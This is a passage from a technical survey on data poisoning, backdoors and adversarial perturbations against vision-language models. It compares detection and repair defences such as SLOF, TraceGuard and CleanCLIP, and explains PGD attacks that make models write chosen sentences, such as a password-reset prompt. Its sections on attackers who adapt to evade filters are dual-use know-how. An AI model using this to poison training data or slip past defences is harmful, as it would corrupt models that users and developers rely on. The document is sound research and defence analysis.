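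This attack computes the perturbation with the same kind of feature matching as Shadowcast, here between the statue and a picture of a cat. Its budget is 16/255, twice Shadowcast's. Shadowcast poisons the VLM that trains on the pictures, whereas this attack misleads a VLM that is already trained, and the error passes to another model.

The table shows how often captioning models described the attacker's subject and left out the real one. In the first column, the attacker had access to the captioning model's own encoder. In the second, the attacker computed the perturbation on eight public encoders and hoped it would transfer to the captioning model. The second column covers only four pairs of subjects, chosen because they had been easy to confuse, so it may overstate how often the transfer attack succeeds.

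| Captioning model | Attacker has the encoder | Attacker uses surrogate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 89% | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 93% | 81% |
| CogVLM | 91% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | not applicable | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | not applicable | 45% |

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 captioned pictures, aiming to corrupt 25 subjects with 125 mislabelled pictures each. In pictures the model generated for those subjects, a CLIP classifier failed to recognise the requested subject 88% to 98% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. With only 25 mislabelled pictures per subject, the rate was still 58%. Garbled pictures therefore count as successes for the attacker.

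The main experiment favored the attacker because poison made up a quarter of the fine-tuning data. In the only run that trained a generator from scratch, poison made up 2.5% of the 500,000 pairs, and the failure rate was 97%. Even 2.5% is hundreds of times the share of LAION-400M that $60 would buy, although the attack targeted 25 subjects at once.

The "over 73%" success against the commercial services reported in the abstract is the failure rate of generators trained only on perturbed pictures that had already fooled those services. Fewer than half of the perturbed pictures did. However, an attacker could make the same selection by paying to caption each picture before posting it, at $1.50 or less per thousand captions. Wu and colleagues told both companies about the attack, and Microsoft replied that it saw no security impact.

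Developers can disrupt the attack, but a prepared attacker can adapt. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning reduced mislabelling to zero, but it rose to 89% when the attacker designed the perturbation to survive compression. Discarding pairs whose picture and caption had dissimilar CLIP embeddings caught all the poison at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 6% of it once the attacker had also optimised against that check. Cleaning the pictures with DiffPure held mislabelling to 1.7% even against the adapted attack. However, it obscured the meaning of clean pictures so much that the usual quality filter would have rejected over a quarter of the dataset.

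Attackers can also control captions without feature matching. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made captioning models write chosen captions 94% to 96% of the time by altering 7 of the 577 patches into which the models divided a picture. The attack is universal, meaning that the attacker does not have to compute a new alteration for each picture. Parekh was concerned about offensive captions that evade content moderation, but false captions produced this way could also end up in training data. A VLM trained on another VLM's captions should be vulnerable to the same kind of attack as an image generator, though Wu and colleagues tested only generators.

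### Documented cases

As of October 2026, no one is publicly confirmed to have maliciously poisoned the training data of a deployed VLM. Press coverage of the threat relies largely on laboratory work. For example, ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites a 250-document experiment on text-only models.

Some people openly try to spoil training data. Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues presented in 2024, lets artists perturb their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong features. It does not fool the VLMs that write captions, but Wu and colleagues have published their attack code and plan to release a version for artists, called Hemlock, that would fool them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists with the broader aim of making commercial chatbots useless. None of this shows that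 a deployed VLM has learned anything false as a result.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. The audits of LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions were possible because those datasets are public, but companies rarely disclose what data they train their commercial models on. A successful backdoor would also leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged, so users would have no reason to report a fault.

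## Trials of methods that find or remove poison

Developers who cannot rule out poison can filter the data before training, train in a way that weakens false associations, repair the finished model, or search it for a trigger. Researchers have tried all four approaches on CLIP-type models, mostly against backdoors. Trials on generative VLMs are fewer and more recent.

### Finding poison by its neighbours

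Huang and colleagues filter data by finding pictures with unusually isolated embeddings. The developer first trains a CLIP-type model on the suspect dataset, including the poison, and uses the model to embed every picture. The detector then compares each picture with a random batch of 2,048 pairs.

Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch. A large distance may only mean that the subject is rare and that all pictures of it lie far apart. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), an established measure from data mining, therefore compares the distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

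$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. Suppose $k$ is 3, the picture's distance is 0.8, and its neighbours' distances are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. The ratios are 4, 3.2 and 2, and the score is their mean, about 3.07. A picture in surroundings as dense as its neighbours' scores about 1. Huang and colleagues set $k$ to 16. They also tried a variant called DAO, which adjusts each ratio for the local geometry of the data, and got nearly the same results.

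A backdoored model embeds patched pictures close together and far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch with one poisoned picture has an 81% chance of containing no other ($0.9999^{2047}$). In that case, the poisoned picture's sixteenth-nearest neighbour is clean and far away. If a batch held many poisoned pictures, they would be each other's nearest neighbours and might not look isolated.

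Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch holds about 100 poisoned pictures, enough to fill each other's neighbourhoods, yet the AUC for the patch trigger was 0.9987. It fell to 0.63 at a rate of 10%, and increasing $k$ to 256 brought it back up to 0.9999.

The table gives SLOF's results on Conceptual Captions. "Clean flagged" is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the poison.

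| Attack | ResNet-50: ASR | AUC | Clean flagged | Transformer: ASR | AUC | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.9986 | 0.25% | 99.8% | 0.9642 | 22.9% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.9710 | 11.2% | 19.0% | 0.7148 | 79.1% |
| Faint picture blended in | 75.9% | 0.9988 | 0.03% | 95.8% | 0.8843 | 62.7% |
| Three triggers, different targets | 74.7% | 0.9874 | 4.4% | 36.2% | 0.8616 | 56.1% |
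| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 0.9996 | 0.06% | 100% | 0.9851 | 5.7% |

On the vision transformer, the detector did worst on the clean-label and multi-target attacks, which also worked less well there. This makes sense because a trigger that the model has barely learned does not separate its pictures from the others. But the blended trigger succeeded 95.8% of the time on the transformer, and catching 95% of the pictures containing it meant flagging 62.7% of the clean data. The plain distance $d_k(q)$, without the division, flagged only 0.07%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would not know which measure to use.

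Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains. However, detection was less reliable on the larger dataset Conceptual 12M, where SLOF's AUC fell to 0.8973 for a clean-label attack that succeeded 91.5% of the time on a ResNet-50.

The method scored Conceptual Captions in about 15 minutes on four GPUs. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which looks for pairs with an unusually low training loss, took 4.1 hours. Cognitive Distillation, which computes the smallest part of each picture that preserves the model's output, took 11.2 hours. These times exclude training the model that supplies the embeddings, which takes about 100 GPU-hours.

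That training run seems essential. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter they call Det-CLIP, apparently the one by Huang and colleagues. It caught 4.8% of the patch poison while removing 4.95% of the clean pairs, so it did no better than random deletion. This is most likely because they embedded the pictures with a public encoder, as they do for their own method. An encoder that has never learned the trigger will place a patched picture of a dog near other pictures of dogs.

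### Discarding thousands of clean pictures to remove a few hundred

Suppose 300 pictures in a dataset of 3 million are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 285 poisoned pictures and about 30,000 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged picture in a hundred is poisoned. With SLOF's false-positive rate of 0.25% for the patch trigger, about one in 27 would be. At either rate, checking the flagged pictures by hand would mean looking through thousands of clean ones.

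Huang and colleagues instead discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, about 230,000 of them, and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. ASR fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. The exceptions were an attack that used a photo filter, at 9.6%, and one that used three triggers with different targets, at 15.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than one percentage point.

That much data can be removed from Conceptual Captions with little harm because it contains many useless pairs, such as placeholders for deleted pictures. Removing as much from a more carefully chosen dataset would do more harm. Outliers also include genuine pictures of rare subjects, and average accuracy on a standard test may not show whether the model has become worse at recognizing those subjects.

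Catching most of the poison does not always stop the attack. When the filter by Li and colleagues removed 91% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, a text-based attack, the attack success rate (ASR) went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing only the poison the filter had detected left ASR at 79.0%, while removing all of it lowered ASR to 1.6%. Targeted poisoning leaves even less room for error, because three missed pairs can be enough for the attack to succeed.

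### Training on data that may be poisoned

Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum proved that detecting poison and training robustly are equivalent under certain assumptions, but in practice the methods look quite different. Wenhan Yang, Jingdong Gao and Baharan Mirzasoleiman developed two methods for CLIP-type models.

RoCLIP (2023) weakens false pairings by periodically replacing captions. Every few passes through the data, it pairs each picture with the most similar caption in a large random pool instead of its own. A patched picture of a dog captioned as a banana would then probably get a caption about dogs. SafeCLIP (2024) first trains the two encoders separately, so that they learn what pictures and sentences look like without learning false pairings. After brief joint training, it sorts pairs into safe and risky sets by how well picture and caption match. It applies the contrastive loss to the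 safe pairs and uses the risky ones only to train each encoder on its own.

Huang and colleagues compared both with their own filter. The table gives ASR on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtering out 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Faint picture blended in | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
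| Three triggers, different targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

SafeCLIP caused almost no loss of accuracy, whereas RoCLIP reduced it from about 17% to between 12% and 13% for most attacks. In one test by Li and colleagues, RoCLIP reduced an attack's success by 21 points and clean performance by 59. Both comparisons come from developers of rival defences, who had little reason to tune RoCLIP or SafeCLIP. Each 100% for targeted poisoning again means a single success.

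*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model to determine which parts of a picture a VLM should attend to. The language model takes the caption and lists visual features that the picture might contain, such as "hull" and "sail" for a boat. The method keeps the five features that best fit the picture, trains the VLM to match them with regions of the picture, and penalises attention to regions that match none of them. The VLM therefore learns to ignore a patch in the corner, because the patch matches no feature of a boat.

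The method also reduces the weight of doubtful pairs. If $\lambda_i$ is the best match between the regions of picture $i$ and the listed features, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the pair's contrastive loss, training minimises roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

A dog captioned as a boat has nothing resembling a hull, so it gets a low weight.

On COCO, with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a patch made the attacker's caption the top search result for 90.66% of test pictures. Semantic Shield reduced this to 0.9%, compared with 5.35% for CleanCLIP. The gap between the two defenses was larger when the poison swapped two pairs of subjects at once, dogs with boats and trains with zebras. With CleanCLIP, the false captions still reached the top ten for 89.17% of pictures in each swap, compared with 6.45% and 0.0% with Semantic Shield.

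Some of the comparison figures cannot be right. The paper reports that with ABL on Flickr30k, 4.67% of patch attacks reached the top result but only 2.21% reached the top five, which includes the top result. Ordinary searches usually got only slightly worse, though with two swaps on Flickr30k the share of correct captions found in the top ten fell from 68.1% to 62.1%.

Ishmam and Thomas expect the method to work less well on charts and abstract text, which have no clear visual features to list. They also tested it only on poisoned captions that didn't match their pictures. In a clean-label attack, a photo of a banana with a patch added would have a truthful caption and so get a high weight, leaving only the attention penalty to counter the patch.

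### Repairing a model with clean data

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, start from a model that is already poisoned and fine-tune it on clean pairs. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

The first term is the usual contrastive loss. The second has the same form but pairs each picture with an altered copy of itself and each caption with a reworded copy. If $u_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$ and $\tilde u_i$ that of its altered copy, the picture half is

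$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot\tilde u_j/\tau}}$$

A backdoor links a trigger in pictures to text in captions. The second term weakens that link by retraining the image and text encoders separately, each on its own kind of data. In the poisoned model, pictures with a faint blended trigger had an average similarity of 0.19 to the same pictures without it. After the repair, the similarity was 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a model trained without poisoned data.

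Results for a patch backdoor show that both terms are necessary. The models had trained on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and the repair used 100,000 clean pairs.

| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | Attack success rate | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 19.06% |
| Contrastive loss only | 99.8% | 18.49% |
| Altered copies only | 0.9% | 13.05% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 18.10% |

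The paper gives the undefended rate as 99.26% in one sentence but 99.94% in all five tables that report it, so the lower figure is probably an error. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

Ordinary clean training did almost nothing against Bansal and colleagues' poison, which is surprising because Yang and colleagues removed their search-engine poison with just 50 batches of it. They had introduced the poison during a short fine-tuning run on an existing model. Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch and went through the poison 64 times, which may have made the association stronger.

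The repair also needs plenty of clean data. The patch still worked 53.0% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on 10,000 clean pairs, and 50.3% after 50,000. A slight warping of the picture worked only 0.16% of the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs. The patch was the easiest trigger for a person to notice but the hardest to remove from the model. The clean pairs came from Conceptual Captions, which Bansal and colleagues assumed was free of poison. When they used COCO instead, the patch still worked 29.3% of the time and accuracy fell to about 15%.

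They also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP model by fine-tuning it, which gave the patch a success rate of 94.6%. CleanCLIP reduced this to 17% and lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. A 17% success rate is still enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

If the user only needs a fixed set of classes, fine-tuning on labelled pictures works better than on captioned ones. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 0.17% and raised accuracy to about 41%.

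These experiments also indicate that a poisoning rate of 0.0025% can be enough for a backdoor. With 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, ASR without a defence was 95.26%. Carlini and Terzis had found that this amount produced a weaker backdoor, but Bansal and colleagues used captions like those in the test, such as "a photo of a banana", and made more than twice as many passes through the data. At the same rate, CLIP's 400 million pairs would include 10,000 poisoned ones.

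### Recovering the trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor can also search for the pattern that activates it. Neural Cleanse introduced this approach for image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to CLIP-type models. The search looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, that together turn a picture $x$ into

$$x' = m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

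It makes the embedding of $x'$ as similar as possible to that of a chosen caption, with penalties that keep the mask small and the pattern smooth.

Huang and colleagues ran the search twice for a caption nobody had poisoned, "a photo of great white shark", to see how well it does without a backdoor. The patterns worked on 45.37% and 13.09% of pictures, compared with 92.38% for the birthday-cake caption. This supports their suspicion of an accidental backdoor, but the comparison was uneven because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values. The two shark results also differed by 32 points, so it would be hard to set a threshold for declaring a backdoor.

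The defender must also know which output to test. They can try a classifier's classes one by one, but they can't try every sentence a generative VLM could produce.

### Training generative models on suspect examples

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists defences that were mostly designed for image classifiers. They include STRIP, which raises an alarm if a model's output stays the same when its input changes drastically, and Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. Fang and colleagues tried both on generative VLMs with a patch backdoor that had a 98.2% success rate. STRIP reduced the success rate to 88.5% and Fine-Pruning reduced it to 71.3%.

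Their own defence, which reduced the rate to 53.0%, passes each training picture through the model twice, once intact and once with a small region masked, shuffled or replaced by noise. They reason that an ordinary caption will vary a little between the two views, while a backdoor's fixed answer will not. If $\phi$ gives the model's internal features, $p$ its output probabilities, and a tilde marks the altered view, the loss is

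$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\|\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2+\lambda_2\cos(p,\tilde p)+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$$

The second term keeps the features stable, the third penalises identical outputs, and the last penalises overconfident ones.

In tests on OpenFlamingo with COCO, six backdoors succeeded 96.7% to 98.9% of the time without the defence and 27.1% to 58.6% of the time with it. The defence lowered a clean model's CIDEr caption score from 98.9 to 89.4 and roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

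In Fang and colleagues' test of the method's parts, keeping the features stable reduced ASR from 98.1% to 65.6%, and adding the penalty on identical outputs reduced it further to 53.7%. This suggests that the penalty is not the core of the method, although they describe it that way. The penalty also discourages some correct behaviour, since a model asked the colour of a bus should give the same answer when a corner of the picture is masked. All the tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, ten times VL-Trojan's 0.5%, so they do not support the paper's claim that the method works against even a single poisoned example.

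BYE, the method in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), looks for poison after a first round of fine-tuning. It measures how widely the model's attention spreads over each picture. If $a_i$ is the share of attention on region $i$, the entropy

$$-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$$

is high when attention is spread evenly and zero when it all falls on one region. A trigger tends to attract attention, so grouping examples by entropy can separate out the poisoned ones. The tests used LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, with a black square in the centre of each poisoned picture and a poisoning rate of about 10%. Few backdoors would be more conspicuous. Shadowcast's pictures have no such mark, so BYE would probably not find them.

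### A filter that catches Shadowcast

Because the texts in Shadowcast's poisoned pairs match their images, Li and colleagues examine how each pair relates to the rest of the dataset. They use public encoders that are never trained on the poisoned data.

Their most effective measure for Shadowcast compares two routes from an image-text pair to similar examples. Suppose Shadowcast has given a picture of a low-fuel light the embedding of an engine light. Moving first to similar pictures leads to engine lights, and then to other examples with texts about engines. Moving first to similar texts leads to examples about fuel, and then to more pictures of fuel lights. For an unpoisoned pair, both routes should lead to similar examples.

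If the matrix $P_x$ holds the probabilities of moving from each example to its neighbours by picture, and $P_y$ the same by text, the score for example $i$ is the length of row $i$ of

$$P_xP_y-P_yP_x$$

If each route spreads its probability evenly over ten examples, the score is 0 when the ten are the same and $\sqrt{20\times0.1^2}$, or about 0.45, when none overlap. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this measure alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poison. An attacker can't easily avoid detection, because the perturbation that makes the poison work also gives the picture the wrong neighbours. But the measure only works if the perturbation also fools the defender's encoder, and Li and colleagues found that their results depended on which encoder they used.

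TraceGuard combines this measure with five others, including how often a phrase recurs in the dataset. It forms five rankings from them and counts how many place an example in their top 10%. To choose how much to remove, it takes the top fraction $p$ of one ranking and calculates the contrast $c$, the average count inside that fraction minus the average outside. It then picks the fraction that maximises

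$$p\,(c-2)$$

If the contrast is 3.6 for the top 5%, 3.2 for the top 10% and 2.3 for the top 20%, the results are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.06, so the method selects the top 10%. Finally, it adjusts the selection using either phrases that the suspicious examples share or sharp drops in the scores.

The table shows the share of poison that each filter caught and, in brackets, the share of clean data it removed. CLIPScore uses a CLIP-type model to measure how well a picture and its text match, and VDC prompts a VLM to judge whether they are consistent.

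| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Det-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 0% (5.2%) | 14% (23.4%) | 50% (5.0%) | 100% (7.4%) |
| VL-Trojan | 97% (4.6%) | 86% (16.2%) | 9% (4.9%) | 100% (9.6%) |
| TrojVLM | 7% (3.5%) | 18% (20.1%) | 4% (3.9%) | 100% (0.0%) |
| CBV | 8% (4.9%) | 8% (10.6%) | 13% (4.9%) | 90% (5.8%) |

CLIPScore easily detected VL-Trojan's poisoned samples, because their text is about a banana and rarely matches the image, but it missed all of Shadowcast's. Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and removed 5.4% of the clean data.

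TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four poisoning rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried, and the attack needs only 0.3%. The filter also deletes 5% to 10% of clean datasets from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture. The 19 attacks did not include Jian and Yang's gradient-matching poison, which does not depend on giving a picture another picture's embedding.

### Attackers who know the defence

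Huang and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who controls the training run and adds the SLOF score of the poisoned pictures to the loss. The detector's AUC rose from 0.9986 to 1.0000. They explain that the penalty hides a picture only among its neighbours in one batch, while the detector draws different batches. They tried this attack only once, with one trigger. The method in BadCLIP++ seems more promising for an attacker, because it computes a patch that places poisoned pictures among genuine pictures of the target. Det-CLIP caught only 6.3% of BadCLIP++'s poison, but this is weak evidence about the original detector because Det-CLIP also failed on the ordinary patch in those tests.

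Li and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of TraceGuard. When the attacker used BadCLIP++, altering the pictures and using four different phrasings of the target text reduced the share of poison caught to 1%. But these changes also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. Evading detection weakened another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, less. With two phrasings, TraceGuard caught only 12.7% of its poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

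CleanCLIP has done worse, since triggers as simple as stripes usually survive it. The trials of Semantic Shield and the two-view defence used existing attacks, none designed to defeat them. An attacker could probably weaken the two-view defence by avoiding a fixed answer. TrojVLM already adds its phrase to an otherwise normal caption, so most of the output would vary between the two views as a clean model's does.

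## Attacks computed with full access to the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate small changes to a picture that will make the model err, even if its training data contained no poison. Most attacks of this kind use projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that also produced Shadowcast's poisoned pictures.

### Projected gradient descent step by step

PGD extends a one-step method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) presented in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training calculates how the loss would change with each weight. The attack keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change with each pixel value of the picture $x$. The fast gradient sign method then moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

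$$x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\big)$$

The method uses only the sign of the gradient because the perturbation budget limits each value separately. Changing one value by the full amount allowed doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the method does this even for values with little effect on the loss.

The gradient is accurate only close to the picture for which the attacker calculated it. PGD therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

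$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. In a targeted attack, $y$ is the output the attacker wants, and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

In a colour picture, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Suppose a red value starts at 120, the step is 2 levels, and the gradient is positive each time. Four steps take the value to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step takes it to 126. A value that starts at 3 can fall by only 3 levels, because no value can go below 0.

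PGD can stop at a picture that no small step improves, even if a better one exists elsewhere within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated pictures with a much higher loss. Their models classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the conjecture is less certain for an attack that has to make a large model write a particular sentence.

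### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the power of such small changes with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the largest shift in the score within the budget is

$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight is 0.001 and pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 (0.031) allows a change to one input to shift the score by only about 0.00003, but changes to all of them can shift it by about 4.7. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, this shift can raise the model's probability for "cat" from 9% to 91%.

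Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because most of the changes cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.012, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. A model that handles grainy photographs well can therefore still fail on an adversarial perturbation that looks like grain.

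Goodfellow and colleagues reproduced the effect in a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, which had an error rate of 1.6%. A single-step attack with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white, so people could still read them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this. It examined a common type of network, which is made up of many linear regions, and found that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions. The network was also less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Many small changes can still add up in such a network, but the best direction for the attack changes along the way, which is a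 reason to prefer PGD to a single step.

### Three targets for the optimisation

Attackers of VLMs can apply PGD to three different quantities. The first is the image embedding. With $g$ for the image encoder, the attacker can bring the picture close to another picture's embedding, as in Shadowcast, or move it away from its own by maximising

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2$$

The second is the match between the picture and a text $t$. With $h$ for the text encoder, an attacker who wants to break the match minimises

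$$\cos\big(g(x+\delta),\,h(t)\big)$$

The third is the wording of the answer. For a generative VLM with the question $q$ and a desired answer $\hat y$ of $L$ word-pieces, the attacker minimises

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p\big(\hat y_l \mid \hat y_{<l},\,x+\delta,\,q\big)$$

| Target | Parts of the model needed | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Image embedding | image encoder | what the picture appears to show, whatever the question |
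| Image-text match | image and text encoders | which caption, class name or search query fits the picture |
| Generated words | the whole model | the exact wording, for the question used in the attack |

The first two take about the same amount of computation when only the picture changes, because the attacker can calculate the text's embedding once and reuse it. The second suits CLIP-type models, which classify and search by comparing image and text embeddings. The third takes the most computation, because every step has to pass through the language model and back. It is also the most direct way to make a model output something that no ordinary picture would lead it to write, such as the address of a fraudulent website.

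### Captions from an invisible change

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) is an early study of the third target. Schlarmann and Hein considered an attacker who posts an altered image that an honest user then gives to a model. The change had to escape notice, so they used budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. At 1/255, each value in a saved image can only go up one level, go down one level, or stay the same.

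The victim was a version of OpenFlamingo with 9 billion parameters. Schlarmann and Hein used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and ran it for 500 steps on 1,000 pictures per dataset. The untargeted attack gave these results:

| Task | Clean pictures | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
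| OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| VizWiz questions (accuracy) | 17.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

For comparison, human captions randomly assigned to the wrong COCO pictures scored about 3.0. At the larger budget, the model's captions scored worse than that, and some were obvious nonsense, such as "spider web" repeated. At the smaller budget, they were often fluent but wrong. For example, the model described a herd of horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. A user who relies on the caption would be more likely to believe a fluent error than obvious nonsense.

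The targeted attack counted as successful if the output contained the attacker's sentence word for word. "Please reset your password" appeared for 51.7% of pictures at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. A longer sentence, which claimed that a person had suffered severe side effects after vaccination, appeared for 4.0% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. The longer sentence is harder to produce because the model has to get more word-pieces right in a row.

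OpenFlamingo can also take captioned example pictures before the one it has to describe. When the attacker altered four example pictures as well, success with the password sentence at 1/255 rose from 53.2% to 86.0%. Five pictures have five times as many pixel values as one, so the attacker can combine more small changes.

The number of steps mattered a great deal. Schlarmann and Hein varied it on 100 COCO pictures, with a budget of 1/255:

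| Steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

A researcher who stopped the search after ten steps would have concluded that so small a change could not make this model produce a chosen sentence. A success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the share of vulnerable pictures, because a longer or better search might succeed on more of them.

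These attacks used the same short prompt in the optimisation and in the test, but an attacker who posts a picture online can't know what users will ask about it. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that perturbations computed through the whole LLaVA-1.5 model for one task transfer poorly to other tasks, which is one reason to attack the encoder alone.

### Attacking only the image encoder

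Encoder-only attacks do not depend on the question, because the rest of the model receives the image only as the encoder's output. Shadowcast's poison works for the same reason. Mei and colleagues class encoder-only attacks as grey-box.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested the approach on four recent open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. The image encoder made up 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters. For the targeted attack, they randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet pictures with other pictures and ran 50 steps to bring each pair's embeddings together. The untargeted attack moved each picture's embedding away from its original position. It had to start from a very slightly noisy copy of the picture, because the distance between identical embeddings is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

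Each model then described the altered picture in one sentence. A language model judged whether the description matched the target picture or, in the untargeted attack, whether it differed in meaning from the original description. Zini and colleagues give their budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest, 0.05, equals 12.75/255.

| Model | Targeted, 12.75/255 | Targeted, 25.5/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, 12.75/255 |
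|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2 (2B) | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM (7B) | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The untargeted figures need a random-noise baseline, which the experiment didn't include. Adding noise of the same strength would show how often a model's description changes anyway, or how often the judge calls two descriptions different when only the wording differs. The perturbation budgets are also larger than usual. At 51/255, every pixel value can change by up to a fifth of its range, which people would probably notice in a plain area such as a clear sky.

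The targeted figures may understate the models' weakness. Quadrupling the budget barely helped against Granite-Vision and FastVLM, so the attacks were probably limited by the search, which stopped after 50 steps. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps for each Shadowcast picture. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but its descriptions changed in 93% of untargeted attacks, so its embeddings are not stable. A longer targeted search would better test whether the model is robust.

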